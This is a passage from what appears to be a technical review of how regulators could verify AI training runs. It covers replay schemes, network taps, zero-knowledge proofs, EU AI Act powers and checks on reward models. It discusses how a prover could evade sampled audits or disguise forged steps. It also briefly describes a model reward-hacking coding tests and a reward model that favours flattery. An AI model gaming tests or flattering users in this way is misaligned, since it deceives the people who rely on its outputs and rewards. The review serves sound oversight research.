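| 5 with the update skipped | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Targeting backfired in the last case because none of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so most of the draws went to honest steps. The savings are also optimistic because Xia and colleagues chose the number of draws knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. The prover, who reports the figures used in the ranking, could also smooth them to avoid attention. An auditor would do better to base its guarantee on the purely random draws and treat targeting as an extra.

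### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, does most of the checking on the prover's side. It runs alongside the training program, fingerprints the weights at every step, and replays about 1% of the steps on the prover's GPUs. It then produces a certificate that anyone can check later on an ordinary processor.

The fingerprint starts with a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 4, and the sketch is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which equals 5. Raising the first weight to 3.8 changes the sketch to 5.48. To keep it at 5, a cheat would also have to lower the second weight to 3.4. For a real model, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves the sketch intact almost certainly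 has to alter many weights. The sketch after one step must also match the sketch before the next, which makes it hard to swap in other weights between steps.

They tried to defeat the sketch by optimizing against it. Starting from a finished model with 100 million weights, they looked for changes that would alter its behaviour on certain texts while leaving the sketch and its behaviour on other texts unchanged. The check detected every altered model they report.

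The sketch doesn't show whether an update used the declared data, so detecting undeclared data depends on the replays. At a replay rate of 1%, the formula gives a 95% chance of catching a run with 300 false steps, but less than a 10% chance of catching one with ten. When Liu and Sharma tested the system on altered training data, they spread the changes evenly over the run. A prover that concentrated them in a few steps would have a better chance of escaping detection.

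The certificate also contains hashes of the data from every step. A verifier can use them to confirm that a particular text was or wasn't in the declared data, for example to find out whether test questions had leaked into the training set. Because this check compares hashes, it would presumably miss a paraphrase.

For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These are low overheads for a system that records every step, but they depend on running the program that signs the certificate on the prover's machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program with white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately obscure code, and they assume that the prover cannot copy the program, alter it or imitate its output. That protection may be enough for a public leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but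 a company with a great deal to gain would have unlimited time to take the program apart.

The formal security proof assumes a stronger alternative, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves cryptographically that it ran a program correctly. But the speed figures are for the obscured program.

### Other ways to organize replay

Other designs differ in who repeats the training steps and how closely the results must match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, AFTUNE, for customers who fine-tune a company's secret model.

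| Scheme | Who replays | Required match | What the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OVIG* | A paid committee | Within a range measured on honest runs | Honest measurement of that range, most of the committee, and financial penalties |
| SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues | Another scientist | Within a tolerance | That scientist's honesty, and a typical reference run |
| AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues | Secure hardware at the provider | Within a rounding tolerance | The hardware, and the published hash of the base model |
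| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues | Anyone | Every bit | The RepOps library, and other auditors for the steps one has not replayed |

*OVIG* keeps a tolerance so that the prover and verifiers can use different hardware without special software. To set its limits, someone first runs a short stretch of honest training on several types of GPU and records how far the gradients differ. The researchers used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and tripled the resulting limits for safety. In an audit, the committee replays up to 2,000 steps, uses the same batch to calculate gradients at the recorded and replayed end points, and checks that the differences stay within the limits.

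The researchers tested how much cheating this allows. They picked 100 predictions of a language model that were correct but easy to change, and altered each training gradient to push the model towards the wrong answers. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of the predictions. When they kept the alterations small enough to pass the audit, it changed none. The study did not cover attacks that directly target the optimizer state.

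When a committee of five audited 5% of the record, verification added 14.3% to the computation. Storage fell from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes when the prover kept evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step. The researchers estimated that logging rounding decisions would have taken over a thousand times as much storage. The run trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, so training all of them would take far more storage.

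An audit of 5% of intervals will usually miss a single false one, so *OVIG* requires the prover to put down a deposit. If cheating is worth $1,000 to the prover and the audit detects it 5% of the time, the prover's deposit and fee must total more than $19,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. This may work for a small fine-tuning job, but if cheating on a frontier model were worth $1 billion, the deposit and fee would have to exceed $19 billion.

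SciCheck adds a statistical check to its random replays. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradients with those the prover reports, for example by measuring how consistently the gradients point in one direction. Reversing the sign of 10% of the gradient's entries reduces that measure to about 64% of its value in honest training. But when Nguyen and colleagues filled the missing part of a record with statistics copied from genuine training, plus a little noise, only replay caught the resulting records, and none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance.

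Because of the reference run, verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, even though the replays themselves take less than 1.5 seconds. The protocol doesn't yet check that the recorded segments connect and end at the submitted model, so someone could record one run honestly and submit a model from another. Comparing the hashes where the segments connect would prevent this.

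AFTUNE protects the developer's weights from the client. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and sends the client hashes of intermediate results. The client then picks parts of the run, and a trusted execution environment on one of the provider's CPUs repeats them and reports only whether the results match. A large model doesn't fit into such an environment, so Jin and colleagues divide the run into blocks by layer as well as by step. A block might cover four layers over three steps. The provider stores the data that pass between neighbouring blocks, so the environment can check one block without loading the rest of the model.

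The client learns nothing about the weights except whether the selected blocks passed. However, it has to trust that the provider can't tamper with a processor in its own building, and physical attacks on such processors succeeded in 2025. The hash of the base model only fixes the starting point and doesn't show how the company trained that model.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, with its training data, code and checkpoints. The release is the largest demonstration so far of exact replay for a model trained from scratch. Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps, using 48 H100s, and published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a different kind of machine, such as a home computer with an Nvidia GPU or an Apple laptop, and should get the same bits.

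Donaghy and colleagues made this possible by extending the fixed order of operations to the whole cluster. The order of the data depends on the random seed and the list of files, not on the number of GPUs. The GPUs also combine their gradients in a fixed order, which a single machine can repeat one GPU at a time. After interruptions, the company restarted from earlier checkpoints and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched.

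Training ran about five times slower than with optimized standard software on the same six servers, not counting hashing, which added about six seconds per step. Gensyn could therefore train OPEN-1B on only a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower than that model on most benchmarks. Moving the hashing from the servers' main processors to the GPUs should remove most of the hashing delay.

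At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, replaying a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years. They propose dividing the work among many volunteers. A thousand H100s could replay every step in about a day, which would catch even a single false step. But an undeclared change would go unnoticed if nobody replayed that step, and the replays depend on RepOps, a proprietary library. The developer would also have to publish everything, which is unlikely for a commercial frontier model.

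## Combined designs for verifying a whole frontier training run

To replay the training of a commercial frontier model, a verifier needs a place where it can use the developer's weights, data and code but cannot take them away. It also needs evidence that the training record covers everything the developer's chips did. Designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore combine replay with network monitoring, chip counts and cryptographic proofs.

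### A cluster that both sides trust

In Shavit's 2023 plan, the two sides replay training records on a cluster that both of them trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how even rival states could set up such a confidential verification cluster. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can rely on their results. The prover controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. It can block cables and radio signals, if necessary with a large metal enclosure, and ensure that the operators carry no storage devices out. The prover brings in its training record, the verifier replays parts of it, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. A pass/fail result is one bit, while the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 6.5 trillion bits.

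Exact replay is easiest on the same type of chip that the prover used, but a foreign verifier may suspect that the manufacturer built in a backdoor. The prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, but the results would then match only approximately. The verifier could also imitate the prover's chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 10,000-fold, so this would work only for tiny tests.

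A secure cluster also doesn't help if the training program itself is rigged. For example, the program could read finished weights hidden in the "training data" and copy them into the model instead of calculating gradients. A replay would reproduce this perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the prover to split its code into separate parts, so that every update has the form

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

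where g_1 to g_i are the gradients so far and u is a short, simple rule. The verifier runs each part in isolation and calculates some of the gradients with its own program. The update rule then never sees the data, so it can't copy weights out of them. A cheat would have to hide the trick in the code that computes the loss, which gives the verifier much less code to search.

### Layers of checks

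Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the prover described its declared work accurately, that this work complies with the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A prover that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst.

The report describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks without the others.

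| Layer | How it could expose a false record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a log of their code, data and results | Flaws are hard to fix once the chips exist |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not fit the declared run | Nobody has a complete method for analysing the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus replay | Chips did more work than the declared runs needed | Wide margins of error |
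| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report the violation | A violation may need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the violation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Sensors also make it harder to forge a training record that passes replay. If the verifier can account for nearly all the chips' work, a prover has little computation left for an elaborate forgery. This partly addresses Choi and colleagues' worry about a company that would use more computation on a false record than on honest training. The accounting is imprecise, because AI chips may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their capacity, depending on the job. A prover could declare that an efficient ten-day job took fifteen days and use the other five for something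 else. To detect this, the verifier would need a good estimate of how fast the job could have run.

Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They think a rule about 90% of a model's training data could be verified, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a prover could break the stricter rule with very little computation. The layers that rely on people have a similar limit. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret training run would probably require many people to keep quiet, while a single contributor might be able to add a few poisoned texts.

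*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar design. They assume that developers will be able to train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI. Even so, they think states could verify rules on data-centre computation by installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate, mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a comparable combination in draft treaty text. Countries would accept continuous on-site checks of chip use, and a treaty body would coordinate re-runs of declared jobs.

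### What a network tap can record

A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs, which exchange intermediate values and gradients at every step. A network tap copies this traffic. Tapping the links between GPUs in the same server would reveal the most, but these links carry terabytes a second and use proprietary technology that manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify. One tap there would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples or process the traffic immediately.

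Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the verifier samples the traffic, re-runs some of the small programs given to the GPUs, and checks that everything fits the declared training code. They call this last check an unsolved problem. Encrypted traffic would also be useless to the verifier unless the prover shared the keys, at least with computers that it supervises.

The verifier doesn't need to interpret the traffic if the training is exactly repeatable. The prover then replays a step and regenerates the same messages, and the verifier only has to compare hashes. The June 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues is based on this idea.

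### The proposal of June 2026, step by step

The proposal covers the initial training of dense language models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. It works as follows:

1. The prover writes a specification of one training step. This lists the layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order of additions, the optimizer, the random seeds and the messages between servers. The prover publishes one hash that commits to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays secret.
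2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the specification.
3. The prover trains with deterministic software. At every step, the GPUs calculate Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the prover publishes these roots in a chain.
4. Taps between the servers hash the messages that pass.
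5. The verifier signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random seed, to which it committed before training began. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers it will check.
6. The prover reloads the stored weights and repeats the chosen steps on its own GPUs. It then proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers follow from the specification and match both the published roots and the hashes from the taps.

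The prover can also commit to a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Each proof then includes a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

Earlier proof systems required fixed-point training, but here the proof follows the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding. That takes far more computation per multiplication, so the prover covers only a random sample of the entries in each matrix. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of a matrix is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If the error affects 0.1% of the entries, the chance rises to about 1%, and if it affects only one entry, the check will almost certainly miss it.

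### Why the tap matters

Without the tap, every hash in the record comes from the prover. Suppose a tiny model has one weight on server A and another on server B. The declared weight on A is 1.5 and the input is 2, so A should send 3 to B. The prover publishes commitments to all these numbers, and a proof confirms that 1.5 · 2 is 3. But the prover could have calculated the numbers on any computer while servers A and B were training a different model, in which A sent 4. The arithmetic in the record would be correct, but it wouldn't describe what the cluster did. A tap on the link would have hashed a message containing 4, and that hash wouldn't match the record.

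The tap also counts. Servers exchange gradients at every step, so a run with more steps than the prover declared produces too many messages. For a rule on total computation, Peigné and colleagues expect this count and a few checks of the input data to be enough. If the prover trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs would detect this with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

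Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a tenfold excess, and 49 checks give the same chance of catching a 10% excess. Enforcing a computation limit this way would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

All this relies on a tap that works and that the prover can't corrupt, and the security analysis assumes both. In the stronger version of the design, the verifier owns the tap. The other version uses programmable network cards that sign their own reports. Developers could install these cards sooner, but the verifier would have to trust their manufacturer.

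Other proposals put the monitoring at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything going in or out. The prover must later show that its declared work explains this traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead limits how much information could leave unexplained. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation predicts it well. If the computation leaves two equally likely choices for each token, a cheat could hide one bit per token. At that rate, smuggling out the 405-billion-weight model would take about 6.5 trillion tokens. The secretly trained model could still do harm from inside the data centre, for instance by helping with research, if its useful results were short enough to smuggle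 out.

### What it would cost

Peigné and colleagues estimate the costs for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million.

| Component | Share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software not yet optimized |
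| Zero-knowledge proofs | about 0.33% | Estimate for 10,610 checks, ten of them of a full step |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps (81 terabytes) | under 0.1% | Calculation |

Determinism slows training far less here than in OPEN-1B, which trained about five times slower than with standard software. Gensyn needed identical results on different kinds of chips, whereas in this design the prover repeats the steps on the chips it trained with. But the slowdown grows with text length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The measurements also left out tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each layer across the GPUs in a server. The deterministic settings that worked with tensor parallelism cut the speed of communication between those GPUs by 64% to 89% for large messages. Peigné and colleagues think special software could avoid most of this loss.

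The storage figure of 81 terabytes covers only 100 steps of training, because each copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes. If a step lasts about a second, as the hashing estimate assumes, the prover would overwrite each copy in less than two minutes. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 terabytes. Instead, the prover could save occasional checkpoints and replay from them, or the verifier could choose its checks separately for each short stretch of training. The security analysis doesn't yet fully cover the second option.

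These costs are far lower than an earlier estimate, which Peigné and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The earlier estimate is for proving the whole computation, while the new costs are for recording the whole run and proving a small sample of it. Proving every multiplication with the new method would take roughly ten billion times as much computation as the training, because one GPU could prove about 11,000 multiplications a second, by the paper's figures, whereas an H100 performs over a hundred trillion a second in training. A sampled proof of one full step costs about $14,000 and takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so even sampled proofs of all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion.

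The estimated cost of proving a full step may also be too low, because it assumes 2,048 tokens, the amount in one small part of a batch. Even OPEN-1B processed about five million tokens per step. Proofs for a frontier step would have to cover many such parts or only a sample of them, and sampling would leave more room for a few poisoned texts. In any case, a verifier that samples steps at random would usually miss a single carefully targeted bad step.

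### What the design does not yet cover

Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest, they think, is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has produced one for a language model with even a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They also need faster deterministic software for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Finally, they need a reliable way to match the bytes on a network cable with the numbers in the training record, because Nvidia's communication software can arrange the same numbers differently depending on its settings.

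Several common kinds of training fall outside the design:

- In mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, each token passes through only a few parts of the network. The model chooses these parts as it runs, so the prover would have to commit to the choices as well.
- In reinforcement learning, the prover would have to record the random seed for each answer that the model trains on, and prove how it calculated the reward. This is simplest when a fixed rule decides the reward, as with mathematics problems that have one correct answer.
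- A run across several data centres uses links that different organizations control, and the verifier would need trustworthy taps on all of them.
- Taps between servers can't see the traffic between GPUs inside a server, so nothing independent of the prover confirms that part of the computation.

Many frontier models use both mixture-of-experts layers and reinforcement learning, so the current design would cover few of them from start to finish.

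Hardware errors can also make an exact replay fail. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. If the run had 100,000 steps and each error fell in a different step, a verifier that replayed 1,000 steps would find one to ten mismatches on average, even if the prover was honest. A dishonest prover could pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors, because nobody has a reliable test to tell the two apart. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the cluster. A regulator would need a procedure like this before it could treat a failed replay as evidence of a violation.

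The fixed specification may also be a practical obstacle. Developers often change the data mixture or settings during a long run, and a new version of one software library can change the exact results. The prover could commit to an amended specification each time, but the verifier would need rules for which amendments to accept.

### How soon it could work

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, somewhat longer than Petrie and Aarne's estimate for guarantee processors. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

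The shorter estimate covers only one stage of training for one type of model, while the five-year estimate is for a system that rival states could rely on. Three years seems plausible for a demonstration on a dense model, if the proof of the backward pass works, but optimistic for a system that a regulator could apply to the frontier models of 2029, since the extensions to mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are still research questions. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work, and they expect that determined states can get around the technical layers until that changes.

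Researchers also disagree about what to build. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is a working paper on monitoring equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centres, and it asks for objections to its goals, threat model and technical approach.

No one appears to have tried a complete combined design on a real training run. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used hardware protection to run safety tests confidentially, but the tests covered a model's behaviour, not how Anthropic had trained it. OPEN-1B is the closest to a pilot for verifying training, but its developer was not keeping anything secret from the people checking it.

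## What these methods could confirm to a regulator about architecture and training design

For now, regulators depend on what developers tell them about training. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose a good deal about how they trained their models, and the EU has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Training verification could check much of what developers must disclose.

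### What European law asks developers to disclose

*Article 53* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested each model. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

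*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the documentation:

- the architecture and the number of parameters (weights)
- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them
- what the developer wants the model to optimize for
- the type, origin and amount of data, and how the developer obtained and selected them
- the computation used, the training time and the energy consumption.

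Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe later adaptations, such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together, where these apply. A voluntary code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form in which companies can record the technical details.

The annex does not mention starting weights, recurrence or memory, though a regulator could argue that they are key design choices. It also doesn't require hashes, checkpoints or logs. *Article 53* empowers the Commission to set calculation methods that make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", but the only items it specifically mentions are computation and energy.

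### What the regulator can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

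Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission can request all the access the developer's employees have, and can order the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. Such access is enough to examine a model's architecture thoroughly.

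The regulation doesn't mention training records or the clusters used for training. The Commission could presumably request existing records as additional information, but whether it could make a company repeat training steps or train with deterministic software is less clear.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, but it normally ends after ten years at the latest. A verifier might therefore want to replay a run years after it ended, when the original chips and software versions are hard to find.

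These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

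All of these were requests for written answers. In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the US (under an executive order that has since lapsed) had all relied on developers' own figures for computation, with no independent technical check. No regulator appears to have tested a training declaration technically since then. In November several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers published an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to run such tests. By Uuk's summary, they argue that the EU should be able to verify claims about things such as computation and test results because the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations.

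### A sample declaration

Suppose a developer submits the following declaration for an imaginary model. For each line, the table lists the most promising way to confirm it, the largest relevant demonstration so far, and what the regulator would still have to trust.

| Declaration | How to confirm it | Largest demonstration | What the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer with 100 layers of one type and 121 billion weights | Read the weights and code | Routine for published models | That customers get the same model |
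| No recurrence, and no memory between conversations | Read the code and inspect the running service | No published test of such a declaration | That inspectors saw all the software |
| Training began from random weights | Recalculate them from a seed, then replay | 1.6 billion weights | The steps nobody replayed |
| 20 trillion tokens from five named datasets | Compare hashes, then replay | 1.6 billion weights | The unchecked steps and the datasets' labels |
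| Main objective: predict the next token | Replay the steps, or prove them in zero knowledge | 1.6 billion weights from scratch; replayed fine-tuning up to 14 billion | The training software and the unchecked steps |
| Reinforcement learning: reward 1 for a correct answer to a maths or coding task and 0 otherwise; a reward model scores conversations | Replay the answers, scores and updates | Small control tasks; separately, proofs of scores from models with up to 8 billion weights | Whoever recorded the run |
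| 1.6 · 10^25 operations in total | Count chip-hours and network messages | No complete test on a frontier run | The counters and the list of chips |

Rules to limit possibly sentient AI might also require lines like those on recurrence and reinforcement learning. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists recurrent processing and learning from feedback to pursue goals among the properties that might indicate consciousness.

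### Reading the architecture

The regulator can check the first line with arithmetic. In a simple transformer of width d, each layer has four d by d matrices for attention and two d by 4d matrices for further processing, for a total of 12 · d² weights. With d = 10,000, that is 1.2 billion weights per layer, or 120 billion for 100 layers. The table that stores 10,000 numbers for each of 100,000 tokens adds a billion. At two bytes per weight, the file should be about 242 gigabytes. A file twice that size would show that the declaration leaves something out.

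A training record adds information about a model's history but not its final structure, so it is relevant here only if the rule covers the model during training. For example, a developer could train a model with extra layers or outputs and remove them before release.

It is harder to establish that customers use the model the regulator examined. Inspectors with access to the company's servers can hash the weights and compare the result with the hash of the examined model. But a service can also load a small fine-tuned addition, such as a LoRA adapter, from a separate file without changing the hash of the main file, so inspectors have to hash everything the service loads. They would also have to repeat the check, or require attestation from the servers, because the company could change the files the next day.

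### Recurrence and memory

The weights alone can't show whether a model has a recurrent layer, which is a layer that uses its own earlier output as an input. If a file contains the weight 0.5, the model might multiply it by a new input or by the layer's previous output, and only the code shows which.

The regulator also needs a definition of recurrence. In an ordinary transformer, each layer passes its results only to later layers. But the model generates one token at a time and takes each new token back as input, which is a kind of loop. It usually also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, which could be called memory. Unless the rule says whether these count as recurrence, a developer could in good faith submit a declaration that the regulator considers false.

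Memory between conversations is usually stored outside the model. For example, a service might save notes about a user in a database and add them to the user's next prompt. Neither the weights nor a perfect training record would reveal this. For models with systemic risk, the duty to describe how the software components fit together should cover such memory.

An inspector could enter a random number in one conversation with the service and ask for it in another. If the service returns the number, it has a memory, but it may have one even if it doesn't return the number. Inspectors would learn more by examining the databases and the state of the running system, as the Commission's regulation allows. They could also hash the weights on different days to find out whether the model is still learning from its users.

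### Starting weights, data and objective

Part of the third line is easy to check. If the developer calculates its random seed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, the verifier can run the same public generator and compare the result with the declared starting weights. This requires no training, so it is practical even for very large models.

Connecting those starting weights to the released ones is the hard part. OPEN-1B has a published hash for every step in between, but the model in the sample declaration is 75 times as large. If the verifier replays only some of the steps, the developer could switch to an already trained model during the others and disguise the abrupt change in weights.

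European disclosure rules cover only part of this question. In the European Commission's (2025) template for the public summary of training data, developers are asked to name any general-purpose models they modified, including by fine-tuning, but only if those models were already on the EU market. A developer that started from its own unreleased model would not have to name it.

For the fourth line, hashes identify the files and replay confirms that the checked steps used them. Someone still has to read a sample of the files to check that a dataset's contents match its label, such as "licensed news". If no complete record exists, tests for traces of training order can support a claim that the model was trained on certain texts.

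The training objective is often only a few lines of code, and replaying a training step confirms which loss function produced that update. But the same loss function can teach a model very different things depending on the data. A model trained to predict the next token in reviews that all praise one company will learn to praise that company. A regulator therefore has to consider the objective and the data together to answer the question in *Annex XI* about what a model optimizes for.

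### Replaying reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier has to check both the updates and where the answers and scores came from, because rerunning the updates on false answers or scores can still produce exactly the right weights.

Consider a model that chooses between answers A and B. A single weight θ sets its preference, and the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. A basic training method called REINFORCE changes θ by

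η · (R − b) · g

Here η is the learning rate, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The factor g is the slope of the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability, so moving θ in the direction of g makes that answer more likely. At θ = 0, g is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

Suppose η is 0.4 and b is 0.5. If the model chooses A and gets a reward of 1, θ rises by 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of A becomes 52.5%. If it chooses B and gets a reward of 0, θ also rises by 0.4 · (−0.5) · (−0.5) = 0.1. A regulator can't tell from the weights which of these happened. This is the forging problem again, with answers and rewards in place of training examples.

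To tell the two apart, the verifier repeats the choice and the scoring. If the model chooses A whenever a random number is below 0.5, and the recorded seed gives 0.3, the model must have chosen A. The verifier then runs the declared reward program on A and checks that the result is 1. For a language model, the verifier has to regenerate whole answers token by token, using the weights the model had when it produced them.

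In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested replay of the environment, the simulated world in which a model acts. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a jointed arm. For each task, Liu trained eight small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and logged their actions and the results in a chain of hashes. A separate program then repeated the recorded actions from the recorded starting conditions and confirmed that the simulation gave the same results.

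This check verifies that the log matches the simulation. Liu notes that it does not recover the weights, gradients or random-number state during training, and cannot show that whoever made the log was honest. Liu used one hardware and software configuration and did not test replay on different hardware. An audit of the sample declaration would also need all the evidence about weights and updates that is missing from this log.

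A language model's environment can also be much harder to repeat. A coding task can run in a saved copy of a software system, but a live website may have changed by the time of the audit, so the developer would need to save every response the model received from it. The verifier could then confirm that training used the saved responses, but would have to trust that they were genuine.

### Verifying the scores of a reward model

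Conversations have no single correct reply, so developers often score replies with a reward model, a neural network usually trained on people's preferences. A verifier who has the reward model can rerun it to check the scores. If the reward model is secret, the developer could prove cryptographically that it produced those scores.

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *VRMaaS* for companies that sell reward scores. They tested it on reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, using texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Proving one score took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds.

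If the developer in the sample declaration had scored a million conversations, proving all the scores one after another would take 1.6 to 6.5 years at this speed. Proving a random sample of 1,000 would take 14 to 57 hours, which is a modest amount of computing for a frontier developer. But if only a few dozen of the million scores were false, the sample would usually include none of them.

A valid proof must also belong to the right answer. In the experiments, a standard proof stayed valid after someone attached it to the wrong request or model, so a developer could have presented a genuine high score for one answer as the score for another. The new system ties each proof to a specific request, set of weights and numerical configuration, and it rejected every substitution tested. However, the proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into numbers, so a verifier has to check that step separately.

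The proof also covers a version of the reward model that uses integers instead of floating-point numbers. The two versions agreed on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases. As with proofs of fixed-point training, the developer would have to use the integer version during training.

### What a reward function does not reveal

Even a perfect replay shows only which reward function ran. A developer might call a score "helpfulness" when the network that produces it gives higher scores to flattery, and those scores would still replay correctly. Liao, Xi and their co-authors state that they do not claim to prove that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

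Simple reward rules can be misleading too. If a model gets a reward of 1 for code that passes a set of tests, it may learn to write code that detects the tests and returns the expected results. The declaration "reward 1 for a correct answer" would then be slightly wrong, because the program rewarded any code that passed the tests. Replay would give a regulator the tests and the model's answers, but the regulator would have to read them to find the problem.

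Networks trained with the same reward can also behave differently. Liu summarized each network's behaviour as a list of rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". On average, two networks trained on the same task shared 56% of their combined rules, but in new situations they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The networks were tiny, so the figures may not carry over to language models, but a regulator who wants to know what a model will do still has to test the model itself.

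### Cross-checking the computation

The figures in a declaration have to agree with one another. Training a simple transformer takes about six operations per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For the sample model, this gives

6 · 121 billion · 20 trillion ≈ 1.45 · 10^25 operations

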